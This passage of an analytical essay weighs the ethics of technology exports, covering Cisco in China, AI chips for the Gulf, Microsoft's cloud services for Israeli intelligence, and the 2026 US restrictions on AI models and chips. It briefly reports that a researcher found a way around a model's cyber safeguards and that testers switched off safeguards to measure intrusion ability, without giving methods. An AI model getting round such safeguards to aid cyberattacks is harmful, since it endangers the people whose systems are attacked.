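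The same may be true of surveillance tools, given how Israelis reacted to the hacking software. It is harder to predict whether this holds for general-purpose chips, because their link to any abuse is less direct and the strategic stakes may be higher.

Opinion also depends on what people know. In Israel, adding one sentence about torture raised opposition to the sale from a minority of respondents to a majority. The US Commerce Department announced the Qatar deal without mentioning human rights, so Americans who know about the deal only from the announcement are in much the same position as the Israelis who read nothing about torture.

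A majority can still be wrong. If most Germans stopped caring about torture, selling weapons to torturers would be easier for their government to defend at an election, but it would do the victims just as much harm. The surveys also leave out many of the people with the most at stake, such as dissidents whom the buyer's police might arrest and patients who might benefit from the technology.

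## Cases of supply: Cisco in China, AI chips in the Gulf, Microsoft in Israel

Unlike survey experiments, which use hypothetical buyers, actual sales produce contracts, emails and sometimes victims, which can reveal what a supplier knew and whether it could have stopped supplying the buyer. Three cases offer an unusual amount of this evidence: Cisco's sales of networking equipment to China, the American agreements to supply AI chips to the Gulf, and Microsoft's cloud services for the Israeli military.

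These sales are well documented because people objected to them. Ordinary uses, such as a router that carries school lessons or a cloud account that stores a hospital's X-rays, rarely lead to leaks or lawsuits, and a company that quietly turns a customer away leaves little trace. Contested cases therefore can't show how often exported technology leads to abuse, or whether it does more harm than good overall. They are better evidence of how a supplier finds out about abuse and what it can still do by then.

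### Cisco and the Golden Shield

In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party outlawed the organisations of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, and began a violent campaign against its members. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of the movement allege that the party wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, to track believers online, and turned to American companies because Chinese engineers couldn't yet build one. They allege that Cisco won contracts after 2001, and that its engineers in California designed a system that identified Falun Gong members from their patterns of internet use and later added video surveillance with facial recognition.

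The plaintiffs say that Cisco knew what the system was for. They allege that senior executives met Chinese leaders and endorsed the aims of the campaign, and that company brochures advertised the system's usefulness for *douzheng*, the party's term for violent struggle. In a 2008 presentation that surfaced outside the lawsuit, Cisco said its products could identify more than 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026). Sales material like this is good evidence of what a company thought its customer wanted, but weaker evidence of what it delivered.

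Members of Falun Gong sued Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. In their complaint, they allege that Chinese officials tortured thousands of believers, and that interrogators used information stored in the Golden Shield, including details about relatives they could threaten, to make believers renounce their faith.

Cisco calls the claims entirely unfounded. It says it sold China off-the-shelf equipment that followed global standards, and never customised anything to help a government censor content, track people or intercept their communications. It also says its sales complied with American export rules. That compliance is weak evidence that the sales were ethical, because American officials review human rights only when an item already needs a licence.

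The dispute over customisation matters more. If Cisco is right, it resembles a firm that sells standard processors. It may still have known how the police would use its equipment, but a rival's routers would probably have worked about as well. If the plaintiffs are right, Cisco designed the part of the system that identified the victims, which would be hard to call a minor contribution.

No court has decided which account is true. A district court dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Appeals court rules that lawsuit accusing Cisco of enabling Chinese regime's persecution* quotes Judge Marsha Berzon's finding that the allegations, "accepted as true", plausibly described a company that gave essential technical help while aware that torture was substantially likely. The Supreme Court ended the case on 23 June 2026,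 before any trial.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". The statute doesn't list the wrongs that people may sue over. In a 2004 case, *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain*, the Court had said that judges could themselves recognise a few rights to sue, but only if the international rule at issue was definite and widely accepted and allowing the suit was prudent.

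Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, held that no new kind of claim could ever pass the test of prudence. These suits inherently affect foreign policy, because even a case against an American company requires an American judge to examine what foreign officials did. Creating rights to sue is also Congress's job, and in decisions since 2004 the Court had told judges to hold back if there was even one sound reason to think Congress might hesitate. The possible effect on foreign relations is always such a reason. Barrett found another in the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, in which Congress had already chosen a narrower remedy. She concluded that because judges can't create a right to sue over the abuses themselves, nobody can sue Cisco for assisting in those abuses.

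One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued the two executives under the 1991 act, which applies to anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. Barrett held that this word doesn't cover people who only help the torturer, and that Congress would have mentioned accomplices if it had meant to include them. The vote on this point was 8–1, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*, with only Sotomayor taking the view that a company that equips a torture chamber also subjects the victims to torture.

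Two other justices joined most of her dissent on the older law. She pointed out that Cisco had not disputed that the alleged abuses broke clear international rules, or that international law holds accomplices responsible. She would have judged the danger to foreign relations case by case. Here, Congress and the State Department had condemned the persecution for years, and China had not asked the Court to stop the suit. In earlier cases, the Philippines and Papua New Guinea had urged American courts to go ahead. She also doubted that companies faced a flood of claims, because a study had counted only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, and only 52 of them succeeded.

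The justices were arguing about who may sue in American courts, not about whether Cisco had done wrong. Barrett acknowledged that such cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts" and said that Congress, the president or international bodies might provide redress. Someone could accept all her reasoning and still think Cisco behaved terribly. Sotomayor's dissent doesn't establish that it did, because at this stage of a lawsuit judges must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

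The American government supported Cisco before the Court while repeating its condemnation of China's treatment of Falun Gong. This makes sense if the government wants to keep control of its relations with China, but it does little for the victims, who now have no obvious place in the United States to test their evidence.

The ruling also removes a reason for other suppliers to be careful. Barrett noted that some earlier defendants had paid millions of dollars to settle suits under the statute. In July 2026 the military contractor CACI (2026) cited the decision when it asked an appeals court to throw out a judgment for Iraqi detainees who said its employees had conspired in their torture. Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief in the case, argued in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that American companies could now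 help foreign repression more freely. Critics in the president's own party included Rep. Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, who said in his office's *Rep. Smith denounces the Supreme Court’s ruling* that all victims of abuses which American companies enabled or assisted "deserve their day in court". Congress could reverse the result by changing the law. Until it does, export licensing is probably the most important legal check on sales like these, and officials decide on licenses before anyone knows what the buyer will do.

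### Chips for the Gulf

The Gulf agreements are at a much earlier stage, and nobody appears to have shown that either government has used the new chips for repression. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls the company.

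The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that will cost about $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco are among the partners. Stargate UAE was the first project of OpenAI for Countries, which OpenAI started in May 2025 to help governments build data centres and offer its models to their citizens. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread democratic AI, but its first partner was a monarchy whose people can't vote out their rulers. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services.

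Saudi Arabia is buying chips through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Humain and Nvidia planned up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, which would take several hundred thousand chips. The first order was for 18,000.

The suppliers know that governments will use these systems, but they know much less about how. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. That would include agencies that treat patients as well as those that watch dissidents. Emirati officials also expect to store military data in the wider network of data centres. In Saudi Arabia, Humain's Nvidia-powered cloud already runs government work, though the company hasn't said publicly which ministries use it.

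Deliveries have been slower than the announcements. Washington approved the first large sales only in November 2025. The Emirati ambassador confirmed the first delivery on 8 May 2026 but didn't say how many chips it included, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). In August another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, announced a deployment of 16,000 Nvidia chips as part of an expansion that also includes a data centre in the United States (CairoScene, *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI*, 2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that Humain started running a system built on AMD and Cisco products the same month. In October, Humain announced plans for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, with more than half of the new capacity for an unnamed American customer, according to The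 National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain still needs American approval for such purchases.

### Two objections and one set of safeguards

Most American critics of the Gulf agreements worried about China. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, complained in May 2025 that nobody had explained how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. This objection is about diversion, and it would not apply if the data centres were perfectly secure.

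The human rights objection would remain even if no chip left the Gulf. In 2016 somebody tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program. The authorities arrested him the following year, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison for what he had written online. Saudi courts have imposed longer sentences for social media posts. Governments with these records might use AI to find such posts faster and to identify anonymous authors. The study of Huawei's projects lends some support to this fear, since it found that imported communications equipment increased digital surveillance in autocracies.

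The safeguards mostly address diversion. The Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. Washington's approval in November 2025 also depended on security assurances and on a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of controls the two countries jointly oversee. Emirati officials say this arrangement ensures responsible use, but as publicly described, it covers the security of the technology and sets no limit on how Emirati agencies may use it on the country's own residents.

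Some of these controls could still help protect residents. Officials checking for Chinese users might also notice that the secret police were using the chips. But the agreement would have to require officials to act on what they found. Otherwise, Washington could learn of an abuse through joint oversight and tolerate it, which would make its complicity harder to deny.

The war with Iran exposed a danger that neither objection covered. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, which lies near an air base that hosts American troops, as a possible target. Emirati officials are now considering air defences and underground buildings, and will probably spread the rest of the campus across the country. The alliance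 with America that brought the Emirates its chips has also made its data centres targets, and much of the harm from an attack would fall on local people.

### Money in the other direction

American AI companies also want Gulf investment. In July 2025 WIRED reported on a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek money from the Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought the region had more than $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's next funding round that September.

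Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it control of powerful AI, and he continued to oppose putting very large training clusters in the Gulf. The distinction is reasonable because a dividend makes a ruler richer without giving his police a new way to find critics, and rulers with oil money can already afford almost any police equipment they want. His argument from competition is weaker. He blamed rivals for starting a race to the bottom by taking Gulf money, then concluded that Anthropic had to take some too. Any of those rivals could use the same argument to justify taking the money, as could any arms exporter with competitors.

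The memo also identified a subtler risk, which is that an investor who might pay for the next round has influence even without a board seat. Amodei worried that this would make later demands harder to refuse. OpenAI is more exposed to the problem because its investors may also be its customers. Lee reports that in November 2026 Gulf funds were discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI while the company was selling services to Abu Dhabi's government. If an Emirati ministry misused a model, OpenAI could switch it off within minutes, but doing so might offend one of its largest backers.

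### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sells Israel's Ministry of Defense software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit had itself intercepted millions of calls in Gaza and the West Bank, and it kept the recordings in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed them with AI, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*.

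Three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had said it found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. But Microsoft acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. A review with those limits could easily miss an abuse, so finding none was only mildly reassuring.

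Employees and activists had been protesting for months, and shareholders had asked questions. On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate. The lawyers examined Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, but not the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

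On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions. His statement, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, cited standard terms of service that forbid customers to use Microsoft's technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its promise of privacy. Microsoft used an ordinary contract to impose a moral limit on Israel, a close American ally, without needing an export official to take part. The terms are harder to dismiss as a pretext because they apply to every customer.

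The withdrawal may have done little for the people on the recordings. According to the Guardian's account, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions.

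The invented surveillance system, which did 100 units of harm over five years, shows how much the effect of Microsoft's refusal depended on Amazon. If a rival was certain to provide an equally harmful service after a two-week interruption, the refusal prevented less than 1 unit of harm. If there was only an even chance that any rival would agree, it prevented about 50 units in expectation. Microsoft could hardly have known which was closer to the truth. It could have made a replacement less likely by telling other cloud providers what it had found, much as European governments notify one another when they refuse an arms licence.

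Refusing was still worthwhile if a company shouldn't take part in a wrong even when others are willing to commit it. The refusal also showed other customers that Microsoft sometimes enforces its terms. A military that wants to avoid another interruption might behave better, or it might build its own data centres, where no supplier can see what it does.

Microsoft kept its other business with the ministry, including work to protect Israel from cyberattacks. The cybersecurity work is easier to defend than storing the recordings because, like an anti-aircraft missile, it is hard to use against a crowd. But the ministry also still buys Microsoft products for military purposes, as Amnesty International pointed out, and those sales need a separate justification.

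Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington finished its work without changing its factual findings. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The company is now strengthening its checks before signing national security contracts and reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances abroad. Employees can report concerns about misuse anonymously. These are sensible changes, but they rely mostly on staff who know what a customer is doing and are willing to say so, and an engineer with an Israeli security clearance might not be free to tell colleagues in America.

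### Knowledge, tailoring and the power to stop

| | Cisco in China | Chips in the Gulf | Microsoft in Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier knew | Allegedly, that police would use the system to find and torture believers, which Cisco disputes | That states with records of repression would be users, but few details of the uses | Its first review found no misuse, and press reports then supplied specific allegations |
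| Whether it tailored the product | The plaintiffs say yes, Cisco says no | Chips are general-purpose, but suppliers can adapt models to a government's work | It sold general storage and AI services, and says it supplied no surveillance software |
| Whether it could stop | It could end support but not recall equipment | It can refuse further chips and cut off online models, but has little control over installed chips | It could disable the services, but the customer appears to have moved the data first |

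Suppliers that tailor a product to a customer tend to know more about how it will be used. Engineers can't design a system to recognise one religious group without learning which group it is, so if the allegations against Cisco are true, it can't plead ignorance. A company that rents out storage may learn only how much of it the customer uses. If the law punished only suppliers that tailor their products, other suppliers would have a reason not to ask how theirs are used.

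Microsoft's experience suggests that a supplier can learn a lot without reading anyone's files. It acted in September on evidence from its own business records, and much of that evidence probably existed in May, when the company said it had found nothing. Unusually large storage orders from a military intelligence agency are a good reason to ask what the agency is storing. The Gulf suppliers will have similar records, and OpenAI may learn more than Microsoft did if its staff help ministries adapt its models. That help would also bring OpenAI closer to Cisco's alleged role in China.

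The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE make up only 4 per cent of the planned campus, so American officials can still refuse most of what the Emirates wants. They will lose this power gradually as deliveries continue. Humain and its suppliers advertise local infrastructure as giving buyers control over where data are stored and how models are customised. This control protects a Saudi hospital from an arbitrary American cut-off, but it would also protect the Saudi police if a cut-off were justified.

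A supplier that wants to be able to stop supplying a buyer should therefore settle the terms before the buyer has paid for a data centre or invested in the supplier. The contract could forbid mass surveillance of residents, as Microsoft's terms did, and name someone independent to investigate complaints. It could also let the supplier suspend service to a single agency without cutting off hospitals. Gulf governments might refuse such terms, but they wanted American chips enough to give up AI ties with China. Washington has not publicly asked them for a comparable promise about their own people.

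## Cases of refusal: the 2026 US restrictions on AI models and chips

In 1987 the United States refused to sell India a Cray XMP-24 supercomputer and offered a smaller model instead. Talks had earlier been deadlocked for a year because the machine could forecast the monsoon or help design nuclear weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, wrote to President Reagan that the computer had acquired "a special symbolic status" (National Security Archive (1987)). India accepted the smaller model days before Gandhi visited Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told parliament that the smaller model had identical processors but less capacity, and met the country's needs (Rajya Sabha (1987)).

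The sale came with strict conditions. Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray* that the computer stayed under direct American security at a Delhi weather centre until 1994, and that Washington blocked its use for space and nuclear research. India's nuclear and defence researchers built their own supercomputers instead. Some American opponents of nuclear proliferation counted that as a success. The compromise improved forecasts for farmers but also gave India a reason to stop depending on American suppliers.

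India had no Cray before the dispute, so a complete refusal would have left its forecasters with the equipment they already had. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government restricted AI models that people in many countries were already using.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's most advanced models at the time were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos that the company had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere, including its foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off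 for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

Lutnick didn't explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive passed the warning to officials.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a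 legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for Anthropic's foreign employees and for certain trusted partners and their foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. He left the restriction on Fable in place. International users got Fable back on 1 July, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards.

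### A new use of export law

The order relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026). One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

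The department had never before used these powers to treat a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software over the cloud isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But a power designed to keep technology from Russian military intelligence is an odd basis for cutting off ordinary users in Canada.

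Reddie thinks the deeper problem is that export law assumes something moves from one country to another. The weights of Fable and Mythos never left the United States, and users abroad had access only to the models' capabilities. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

### Whether the order was justified

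Preventing hostile governments and criminals from using a model to break into computers is a legitimate aim under either test. It protects Americans, as well as people everywhere whose hospitals and banks rely on those computers. But the order sorted users by nationality, which has little to do with the danger, since anyone who knew how to get around the safeguards could do so. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a Danish hospital's security team.

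Outsiders can't tell whether the order worked, because they can't settle whether other public models could do the same things. If they could, as Anthropic said, an attacker only had to switch models. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the administration didn't publicly explain its decision. The order may have achieved something, since Fable returned with tighter safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff met officials on the Monday after the shutdown. If they had met before Lutnick sent the letter, he might have got the same improvement without cutting anyone off, although officials who thought an attack was imminent would have been reluctant to wait.

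Users in allied countries bore much of the harm. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses and government bodies losing access without warning and usually without any contractual remedy. Companies that reached the models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same moment, and some automated tasks stopped halfway. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The total harm is unknown. Many users could probably fall back on Anthropic's older models or a competitor's, so the damage may have been modest for most of them. A shutdown of a few days could have been proportionate while officials checked the danger, but one that lasted 19 days with no public explanation is harder to defend.

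The partial exemption gave American organisations access to Mythos again before foreign ones, although someone who defends a power grid in Portugal has as strong a moral claim to a useful security tool as someone who defends one in Ohio. Officials can vet American organisations more quickly, which is a fair reason for making others wait a short time. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that producer governments should arrange access for allied security agencies and infrastructure operators in advance, so that it continues even when general access stops.

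Anthropic at least had a procedure for requesting licences and could talk to the people who had made the decision, while foreign users had neither option. Even when a government has good reasons to keep its evidence secret, it can still publish the standard it applied and name somebody to hear complaints.

The order's benefit to American interests is also doubtful, because it depends on how serious the weakness was. Avoiding a major attack was worth a few weeks of lost business if the weakness was serious, but if it was minor, Washington gained very little and gave its allies a reason to look for other suppliers.

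### What dependent countries can do

There are few other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing two months after the shutdown, report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. The fifty top-ranked models all come from those two countries.

A country could try to escape this dependence by training its own frontier model, but that is expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single large training run to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. One frontier training cluster also draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. A country that buys its own hardware may still depend on the US, for chips instead of cloud services. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually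 an American one.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries to give up on training frontier models and to make sure that they can run, adapt and test models that others have trained. Their rough costs are much lower:

| What a country builds | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government cutting off access |
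| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million each | Neglect by global suppliers |
| Model testing and a supply of trained specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or operate a model |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |

They also recommend that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably one from each producer country, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. Organisations with critical work should practise switching to it. Governments should negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and remedies. Small countries can share the cost of computing centres. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a poor country will almost certainly get more protection from patching its software and managing its passwords than from training a model.

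The reserve model has improved but still has limits. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that British and American government testers compared with leading closed models. On a simulated company network, K3 completed a full intrusion in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. A defender who relied on K3 would have a weaker tool than an attacker with full use of the best closed models.

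Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its K3 model. A ministry that has stored the weights but lacks these chips can't use them, and it may need an export licence to buy American ones. The weights could also become harder to get. The Chinese government could stop companies from releasing their best models, and there were reports in July that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies publicly defended open weights, partly because people who protect computer systems need models as capable as those that attackers use.

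Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one case and that the June order may prove an aberration, but argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. Five months later, Washington issued a much broader restriction, though under a different power and on chips.

### The November chip rule

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced American chips had been renting time on them in Southeast Asia. Suspicion centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, which had spent more than $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips in two years. The company denies that any of the chips went to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Critics accused the Commerce Department of doing too little about Megaspeed. On 16 November the department published a rule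 at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

The rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and officials decide applications case by case. They consider American security and foreign policy, how well the receiving country enforces its own export controls, and how far it cooperates with Washington. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report each month on the chips and who will use them.

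The rule's other condition applies anywhere in the world. It requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide a large amount of compute to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review. A data centre also has to tell its supplier how it checks who owns and controls its customers. If it won't, the supplier is legally presumed to have known about a forbidden use. The condition also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

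China's foreign ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect Chinese companies, without saying how (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chip*). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to what people do in another. The description is fairly accurate, because a Malaysian firm that rents computers in Johor to a Chinese customer may break no Malaysian law but now needs American permission. On Valentini's definition that is coercion, which is acceptable only if it can be justified.

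American officials could reply that buyers of American chips know the chips remain subject to American law. This is a good answer for chips sold after the rule appeared, but a weaker one for a company that bought its chips and signed its customers before that business needed a licence.

### The effects in Southeast Asia

Malaysia has the most to lose in the region. Shares in two of its data-centre suppliers, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell nearly 20 per cent the day after the announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that investors and lenders began to reconsider projects that depend on Chinese demand.

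The harm to the whole economy looks much smaller. In the worst case that the Malaysian bank CIMB considered, the rule would disrupt data centres for six months, delay a quarter of current construction and lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The estimate dates from the week of the rule, and a longer disruption would do more damage. Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

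Malaysian officials promised to comply, but the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his government had received no proof that any tenant had illegally re-exported chips, and added, "We cannot simply accuse" (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially explained the requirements. Singapore also asked for clarification and said it would not tolerate companies that used the country to evade foreign export controls.

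Malaysia's ministry didn't know how many Chinese customers the country's data centres had. One analyst found this understandable, because the law had never required operators to disclose it and most had promised their clients confidentiality. Some operators provide only the building and power, and may not know who uses the computers (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026)). The lack of records makes Washington's suspicion harder to refute, but it also means a Malaysian firm could lose its chips because of a customer it didn't know about.

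On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He has little power to enforce that distinction, because the data centres those investors are building need the chips.

### Whether controls slow Chinese developers

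Chinese AI companies were trying to secure overseas capacity before Washington acted, according to a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal. This is the best evidence that the rule will hurt Chinese developers, because they would probably not have hurried if they had good enough chips at home.

People in the Chinese industry also expect trouble. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the Shanghai investor Bob Chen says the chip rule and American efforts to prevent distillation amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Zhang Yi, who runs a technology research firm, expects acute pressure on companies training large models. Both think the pressure will speed up the switch to Chinese chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next main models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba says it is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips. If these models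 turn out well, American controls will be much less effective.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls will largely fail to slow China, partly because of smuggling and partly because AI progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware. Chinese experts told the Global Times that the November rule would not stop the country's steady development, but the Global Times is a state newspaper and was unlikely to quote anyone who disagreed (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*).

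A rough calculation shows that a moderate shortage of compute probably delays a developer by months, not years. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If a developer has half as much compute as a rival and neither can buy more, it reaches the same level eight months later. If both also double their compute every year, the delay falls to about five months, and a developer with a quarter as much compute is about ten months behind. On these assumptions, American developers would have the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants only if their Chinese rivals had between a sixth and a thirtieth as much compute. The calculation is rough because it treats Chinese algorithms as equally good and ignores distillation, data and talent.

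Chinese models have moved closer to American ones since the controls began in 2022, but nobody can observe how fast they would have advanced without the controls. The November rule may provide better evidence, because it cut off a known source of compute on a known date. If the next Chinese models arrive late or rely heavily on compute-saving methods, the rule probably mattered. A strong model trained entirely on Chinese chips would suggest that the delay was short.

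### Weighing the chip rule

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule's stated purpose is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. Keeping compute from an army that might use it to attack people is a legitimate aim under both tests. But the rule covers nearly every Chinese company that wants a large amount of compute, including those with no military connection. Under the moral test, restricting all of them is justified only if the democratic-lead argument is right or if officials can't tell which companies would help the army.

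Officials have also given conflicting reasons. In January 2026 BIS said that selling H200 chips to China under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". In November it treated renting similar chips to Chinese companies as a security problem. The rules are fairly consistent, since both kinds of transaction now need case-by-case approval, but a Malaysian official could reasonably ask which reason the US government believes.

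The harm to ordinary people seems moderate so far. Chinese companies that build applications told AFP, in a report carried by The Korea Times, that they had noticed little effect because few of them train their own models. A patient in Wuhan may therefore lose very little in the short term, while the developers of frontier models, whom Washington wants to slow, lose more. This makes the rule better targeted than it first appears. Ordinary people could lose more if Chinese developers fall behind and those applications have less access to good technology.

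The exemption for American companies is harder to justify to people in the five countries. Suppose a locally owned firm and an American firm in Johor want the same chips, and neither has a Chinese customer. The local firm needs a licence, while the American firm's supplier only has to file a monthly report. Officials may trust American companies more because they are easier to punish, but the exemption also helps those companies win business. A university in Bandung can still rent compute from an American cloud, but it will depend more on suppliers that Washington can order to stop serving it.

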